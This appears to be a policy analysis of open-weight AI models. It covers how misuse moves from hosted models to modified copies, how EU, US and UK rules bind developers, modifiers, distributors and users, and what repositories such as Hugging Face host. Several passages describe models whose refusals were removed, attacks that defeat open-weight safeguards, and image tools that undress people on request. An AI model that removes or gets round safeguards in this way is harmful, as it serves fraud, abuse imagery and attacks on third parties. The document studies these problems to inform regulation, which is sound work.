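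He opposes banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models because people who plan cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He argues that a ban would restrict the wrong people and leave misusers with the same models as before. Gomes agrees with him on this point.

Amodei thinks open-weight models may pose a higher risk than closed ones because developers lose control of them after release. He also rejects the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, for example, he argues that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

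Commey's formula for a head start gives defenders only a 34% chance of finishing first, however long the window, if they need two years on average and adversaries find substitutes at the baseline rate. In hacking, where a fix can take days, the formula can give defenders a much better chance. A single rule for releasing all open-weight models would therefore fit at least one of these fields badly.

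Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He would also keep advanced chips from China and crack down on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The last two measures would slow the arrival of new substitutes rather than restrict existing ones. Commey notes that chip controls cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. Anthropic sells hosted models and would gain from slower open-weight competition, and many of the letter's signatories would gain from faster growth, but these interests don't show that either side's argument is wrong.

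Official bodies have been more cautious than either side. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but advised the government to build the capacity to monitor models and act as they improved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says countries share an interest in managing the misuse of open-weight models, because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release.

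The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no specific policy recommendations, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Displacement makes both problems worse. If users can easily get around a restriction by moving elsewhere, a government might keep it for years without noticing that it doesn't work, because the people who left no longer appear in anyone's logs. But if the government waits for better evidence, a developer may release the weights in the meantime, and no later decision can undo that.

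Amodei's tests would settle only part of the disagreement. A test before release can show how much a model would help an attacker or a defender, which is the usefulness term in Commey's formula. It can't show how soon either would have found a substitute, or how many casual misusers would start using the model because it was free. Commey lists these among six quantities that the formula needs and nobody has measured. Estimating them would require recording who gets access after each release, how long they take to use the model, and what they could have used instead.

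## Rules for developers, modifiers, distributors and users

Governments have had to regulate AI models without those measurements. A rule limits the loss from displacement if it makes the alternatives to hosted models harder to obtain or use, or if it reduces the harm people do with them. A rule that only burdens hosted models does neither, and may give more people a reason to leave. A rule's effect also depends on whom it binds. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) studies how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a terrorist attack that uses AI. Safeguard removal also involves downstream modifiers, who alter models that others released. Most current rules do not cover them.

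### Developers

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

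Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and don't need a representative. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a licence qualifies only if it lets anyone use, alter and share the model freely. A research-only licence doesn't qualify, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

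The exemption matters little for displacement, because none of the duties it removes concerns misuse. Its conditions allow a developer to verify the identity of people who download the model, or to prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. But an identity check applies only to people who download from the developer, and anyone may legally pass on a copy.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train, and the Commission can designate others. Developers of these models, including open-weight ones, must carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

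Some of these duties have more effect on hosted models. Protecting weights from theft achieves nothing after the developer has published them. A hosted provider can find incidents in its own logs, while the developer of an open-weight model learns of them only if somebody reports them. The duty to assess risks before release is the most likely to affect displacement, because it could persuade a developer to filter the training data or keep the weights private.

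Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce all of this with fines, but models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They include Meta's Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, whose refusals the Financial Times removed in under ten minutes. Fines may also be rare at first. The EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expected these to intensify after August, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

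California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. They must publish a report on each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws cover open-weight models, but their threshold is ten times the EU's, and neither is aimed at people who fine-tune a finished model.

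### Testing a model after its safeguards are gone

Neither these state laws nor the Commission's summary of the EU duties expressly requires developers to test their models with refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The EU's duty to assess systemic risk may imply such a test for the largest open-weight models, because anyone can remove the refusals after release.

There is a strong case for requiring developers to test, before release, how a model behaves after deliberate retraining. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that developers test one version of a model, while other people use altered versions that nobody has to test. A good result for the original is therefore weak evidence of how the altered versions will behave. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make this kind of pre-release testing a research priority.

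A test would not make a model harder to alter, so its value depends on what happens after a bad result. The MAIAM proposal sorts models into three tiers. Educational models would be openly available, more capable models would require registration and some logging, and frontier models would not be downloadable. If someone showed that a model's safeguards could be removed, the model would get the narrowest access in its tier, or move to the next stricter tier until its developer supplied better evidence.

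Applied literally, that rule would let hardly any model stay in the middle tier with open weights. Hossain and colleagues got high compliance with harmful requests from all 21 open-weight models they attacked, and tamper-resistant training has mostly failed. A more workable test would measure what a modified model can do and compare that with what other modified models already do.

Developers also need a reason to act on what they find. Commey describes a private developer as maximising its profit minus a share, χ, of the harm from a release. The share ranges from 0, where the developer bears none of the cost of the harm, to 1, where it bears all of it. With open weights χ is probably low, because investigators may never learn which model an offender used, and the developer can blame whoever altered it. Liability could raise χ, but only if somebody can trace the harm.

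### Modifiers

Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual indicator is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Safeguard removal comes nowhere near this. A common estimate of training computation is six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens therefore takes:

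6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

If the original model took 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about 800,000 times as many as the fine-tuning used. A data-centre chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would finish the fine-tuning in about three hours but would need 264 years to reach the threshold.

The guidelines include fallback thresholds for a modifier who doesn't know how much computing the original took and can't estimate it.

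| What the modifier knows about the original model | Threshold, in operations | Threshold as a multiple of the fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| It took 10^25 operations | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 800,000 |
| It has 70 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10^24 | 500,000 |
| Computing unknown, but the model has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 800,000 |
| Computing unknown, and the model has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 8,000 |

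The model in the second row took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the threshold for presuming systemic risk. Unless the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk, neither its developer nor anyone who removes its refusals has to test it for dangerous capabilities. Editing the weights directly is even further from the threshold because it involves no further training.

Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot. The Commission chose the threshold to spare companies that adapt models for ordinary work, and it expects few current modifications to exceed it. A threshold low enough to cover safeguard removal would also cover a law firm that fine-tunes a model on 10 million tokens of contracts, because the two jobs take the same amount of computing.

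It would not restore any refusals either. A modifier who became responsible for an ordinary model would have to document the change, adopt a copyright policy for any new training data and summarise that data. The modifier would also have to assess and reduce risks only if it were a systemic-risk model. The Act applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads a modified model for free may be outside it, however much computing power they use.

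The Commission could judge a modification by its effect instead of the computing it used, because computing is only an indicator, the guidelines aren't binding, and removing a model's refusals arguably changes its risk significantly. The Commission could then realistically pursue a modifier who sells access to the result, but not someone who publishes it anonymously from another country. Copies would also remain available after any penalty.

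Product liability has a similar gap. Gomes proposes that companies deploying modified models should be liable for defects under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Such liability could make a bank or a software company more careful about which model it installs. But the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and Gomes accepts that liability does little about non-commercial misuse.

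As of December 2026, these rules barely affect how difficult or expensive it is to make a modified model. A few accounts produce much of the supply, and 10a Labs found several compressed copies for each original. Rules might therefore achieve more if they applied where those accounts publish.

### Distributors

The Commission's guidelines treat the person who uploads a model to a repository, rather than the repository itself, as the model's provider. Hugging Face therefore has none of a developer's duties for models that others upload, and its own content policy largely determines what it removes.

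That policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. But Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for any of these. In July, Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. Weidmann, who developed one of the removal tools, says that removal only "turns a model into an answering machine".

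Hugging Face has applied the policy inconsistently, even to models that state a purpose. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised for offensive hacking. In November Stokel-Walker found other models still on the site with similar descriptions, including one whose makers claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. Other modified models from the maker of the removed GLM-5.3 version were also still available, one of them only to users who accepted certain conditions. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

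If a site removes models because of their descriptions, makers can avoid removal by changing the descriptions. Removal may still be worth doing, because casual misusers have more trouble finding a model when its description no longer advertises what it does. After Civitai's ban, for example, people used generic file names to hide models of real people. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, similarly distinguishes between criminals' ability to remove safeguards themselves and a site that supplies the result to everyone.

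In the invented population of casual and determined misusers, if repositories made alternatives one unit harder to switch to for everybody, the share of harm that moves would fall from 51% to 40%. If only casual misusers noticed the difference, it would fall to 47%. The second figure is more realistic for a rule about search results and labels, because determined misusers can find a model without them.

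### Image tools that run in a browser

Hugging Face offers files for download and also runs applications called Spaces, many of them free, that let people use a model in a web browser. These models are hosted, so somebody could filter the requests.

In July 2026 the research group AI Forensics published a test of the image tools. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, describe three experiments:

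- The researchers took nine models behind the site's most prominent image-editing Spaces and asked each to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Seven complied with a simple request.
- They had a language model read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the output, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture.
- They set up image-editing Spaces of their own, which recorded what people asked for and always returned an error. In a week these received 1,081 distinct requests, of which 73% were sexual.

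Of the sexual requests, 83%, or roughly 650 in a week, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, and 95% of those people were women. The researchers had not advertised the tools for this purpose. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) concerned a minor.

The study is good evidence that the tools have few safeguards and that people try to misuse them, but it can't show how many people do so. To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or addresses, so one person may have been counted as several requests after rewording the same request in response to errors. A second language model classified the requests, with manual checks on some of them. The researchers also didn't check whether a better-guarded service had refused these people first, so they may be like Ben or like Carl.

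According to a letter from the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Hugging Face reportedly said that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. In the letter, Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company whether it had ever tried either measure and what had prevented it. Each Space runs its own code, so a single filter for all of them may well be difficult. But the AI Forensics experiment shows that whoever runs a Space can record every request and refuse to return a picture. Some Spaces already use a free tool that checks for explicit images. Hugging Face could require such a check in any Space that edits photographs of people.

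A filter could have a large effect on this kind of misuse. Spaces need no graphics card, installation or skill, so they remove the obstacles that stop most casual misusers. If Spaces refused their requests, some users would move to a downloaded model, but probably far fewer than use a free tool in a browser.

### Copies that outlast removal

Removing a model from one repository leaves other copies in circulation, as Civitai's ban showed. In November 2026 a security researcher found five files on Hugging Face that contained a Windows trojan that gives an attacker control of the computer. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled the files after 2,428 downloads, but that one copy was still available through Ollama.

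Nobody disputes that a repository should remove a trojan, so disagreement about policy doesn't explain why this copy stayed up. A shared list of removed files would let repositories recognise exact copies by their hashes. Altered copies would get through, but each re-upload would take some work.

The researcher checked all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face, so the number of models alone doesn't prevent inspection. But checking for a hidden program is much easier than finding out how a model behaves, which requires running it. Two of the infected files claimed to be "uncensored" models. The risk of downloading malware is a drawback of using alternatives to hosted models, and a repository that removes infected files reduces that risk for misusers as well as everybody else.

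### Users and purposes

Laws about what people do with AI avoid some of these problems because they apply whichever AI model someone used. In the choice model, a penalty for an offence lowers the value of the answer, v, on every route. The penalty is less of a deterrent to people using private computers, who are harder to catch, but it also applies to people like Carl, whom hosted safeguards never affected.

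The EU has gone furthest with sexual images. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise creating a sexually explicit fake of a real person and then making it public. An amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems designed to create sexual images of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. The amendment also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, and the bans apply from 2 December.

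The part about reasonable safeguards matters most for displacement, because it reaches general tools whose makers never intended them for abuse. A Space that edits photographs without checking them is a plausible target, though it is unclear whether regulators would pursue the person who made it or Hugging Face. Bouchaud and Semenzin note criticism that the ban's wording is too narrow. If regulators enforce it, people in the EU who can't run a model themselves should find it harder to find hosted "undressing" tools, but the ban will do much less about files that people have already downloaded.

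In 2025 the UK government proposed an offence of creating, possessing or distributing AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. The proposed offence has no computing threshold, so it could cover someone who modifies a model in three hours on one chip, as well as the person who downloads the result. Police could act on possession of the tool alone, before finding any images.

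An offence like this works only for tools with one recognisable purpose. A text model that no longer refuses requests can write a scam script, a crime novel or a security test, so a court could not easily decide what its maker designed it for. The purpose of an image adapter trained on pictures of one person, or on abuse material, is much clearer.

Laws about sharing also apply only after the victim has been harmed. Sharing sexual images without consent is illegal in the US and the UK, as Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* notes, but many victims will not know who made the picture. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) asks governments to set standards for developers and offers to help audit models before and after release. An audit after release can lead to changes in a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it mostly serves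 as a warning about the next one.

### Identity checks on rented computing

Running the largest open-weight models takes more hardware than most people own, so governments could require the companies that rent it out to check who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large AI models.

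Rules from a small number of governments could cover most of this market. Gomes cites research that found 101 cloud regions with graphics processors, in only 30 countries. The US and China hosted 49 of those regions. He also cites an estimate that the US has about three quarters of the computing power of the world's AI clusters and China about 15%.

Identity checks would affect a misuser who needs a model as large as Kimi K3, but not Ben, who runs his model on an ordinary computer. The checks would therefore make alternatives harder to use mainly for difficult tasks, where open-weight models are closest to being dangerous and a delay is most useful to defenders. They would reduce the harm of each use only if the cloud company also monitored what customers did, which raises the privacy objection to wider monitoring.

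Sophisticated adversaries would put more effort into getting round the checks, using stolen accounts or front companies. In Commey's model, each actor chooses how much effort to put into finding a substitute, and more effort means a shorter wait. Raising the cost of effort lengthens the wait, but less than proportionally. In a simplified version where adversaries find nothing without effort, doubling the cost of effort lengthens their average wait from about 13 months to 17. The first efforts bring the largest gains, so adversaries cut back less than one might expect.

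### Controls built into chips

Hardware attestation would go further by having the chip prove what it is running. To counter safeguard removal, Gomes suggests logging training runs and limiting how much computation a chip will perform on work it cannot verify.

A limit on computing would be hard to set because removing safeguards can take no more of it than ordinary use. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. The fine-tuning in the example above therefore uses as much computing as having the same model write 30 million tokens, which a large company might do in a day. A limit low enough to prevent safeguard removal would also interrupt ordinary use, unless the chip could distinguish the two. The chip would also have to distinguish removing refusals from the law firm's fine-tuning, which it could not do by counting operations.

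The other objections are more practical. Somebody has to pay for new chips and for checking their reports, and old hardware would stay in use. A scheme that began with new data-centre chips would also miss people who left hosted services to run models on their own machines. Poorer countries would probably replace their hardware last, and could be unable to use the newest models until then.

Attestation also gives whoever controls it the power to decide what software other people may run. A government could use that power against political opponents as easily as against criminals. Gomes proposes an international body with a role like the International Atomic Energy Agency's, and treats the threat to civil liberties as a problem the scheme has to solve. Until that problem is solved, attestation seems better suited to verifying large training runs in data centres, where there are few operators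 and inspectors can visit.

### Less restricted models for vetted users

A provider can give legitimate users less reason to move to modified open-weight models or unmonitored channels. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February 2026, gives security professionals who verify their identity fewer refusals on defensive work. The MAIAM proposal would turn this into a general system in which regulators, rather than developers, decide what evidence each level of access requires.

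An invented example shows the effect of such a programme. Suppose a filter refuses 1,000 security requests a week, 800 from defenders and 200 from misusers. Defenders take half of theirs to an open-weight model and misusers take a quarter, so 450 requests move and D is 45%. The provider then vets enough defenders to answer 600 of their requests. The filter now refuses 400, of which 150 move, so D falls to 38%. The provider can see 300 more requests a week, but the misusers behave as before and the amount of harm that moves is the same.

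This mostly helps defenders and lets the provider learn what they do. It may also improve safety indirectly. If legitimate customers have another way to get access, the provider can apply a stricter filter to everyone else, because the filter's mistakes do less harm.

Hugging Face's security team would probably have benefited in July if it had enrolled before the attack. A company that applies during an incident may not get access in time, so providers would need to approve hospitals, utilities and software maintainers in advance.

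Vetting also makes approved accounts a target for theft, because an account whose model refuses fewer requests is worth more to a reseller. One dishonest employee at an approved company could do a lot of damage. Closer monitoring of vetted accounts would help, but Commey lists surveillance, dependence on the provider and exclusion as drawbacks of controlled access, and some defenders will prefer to run models on their own hardware for those reasons.

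### Governments that want open weights

Strict limits on open-weight models would need the support of the United States and China, which produce most of them and have both promoted their release. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models as a way to spread American technology. A month later, China's State Council backed open-source AI in its "AI Plus" plan. Each government worries more about the other's models than its own, as the American discussion of sanctions on Chinese developers showed.

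Bills in the US Congress reflect both concerns. Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill would prohibit importing AI technology from China, which could make it illegal to download a Chinese model. Amodei's objection to a ban applies to this bill, since it would make the alternatives more costly mainly for legitimate businesses. A bill that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of the most advanced models to have the Department of Energy test them before release. That would fit the problem better, since no one can make the weights private again once they are released.

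### Preparing for misuse

Even if governments won't restrict open weights and can't recall those already published, they can still reduce the damage from misuse. The 2026 Singapore Consensus made societal resilience a separate area of research because a growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on prevention once a model's weights are public. Their priorities include screening synthetic DNA orders, patching software faster and reporting serious incidents.

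These measures work on every route. A bank that checks an unusual payment by calling the customer back can stop a fraud whether the script came from a hosted model, a modified one or a person. If such measures halved the harm of each misuse in the invented population, the harm that moves to alternatives would fall from 994 units to 497. Displacement would still destroy 51% of the hosted safeguard's benefit, because harm on the hosted model would have halved too. A metric like L can therefore fail to reflect an improvement that matters more to victims than any change in displacement.

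Resilience is also easier to justify under uncertainty, because a hospital that has patched its software is safer whatever the value of D, while a restriction may turn out to have delayed mostly defenders. Signatories of the open-weights letter and supporters of stricter testing could both support resilience measures.

Defences outside the AI model have limits that differ by type of harm. Patching has to keep up with faster discovery of software vulnerabilities, and the Singapore Consensus reports that new AI capabilities raised the number found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Screening DNA orders works only if suppliers in most countries do it. A fake sexual image harms its subject as soon as other people see it, and removing it later undoes only part of the harm. For child abuse images, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues consider the science comparatively mature and see the main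 obstacles as limited adoption, a lack of common standards, and safeguards that people can easily remove.

Providers pay for the filters that refuse requests, but the cost of preparing for misuse falls on banks, hospitals and software maintainers, even though they did not release the model and may never use it. Governments that choose to keep open weights freely available could pay for some of this preparation themselves, or ask the companies that profit from the models to contribute.
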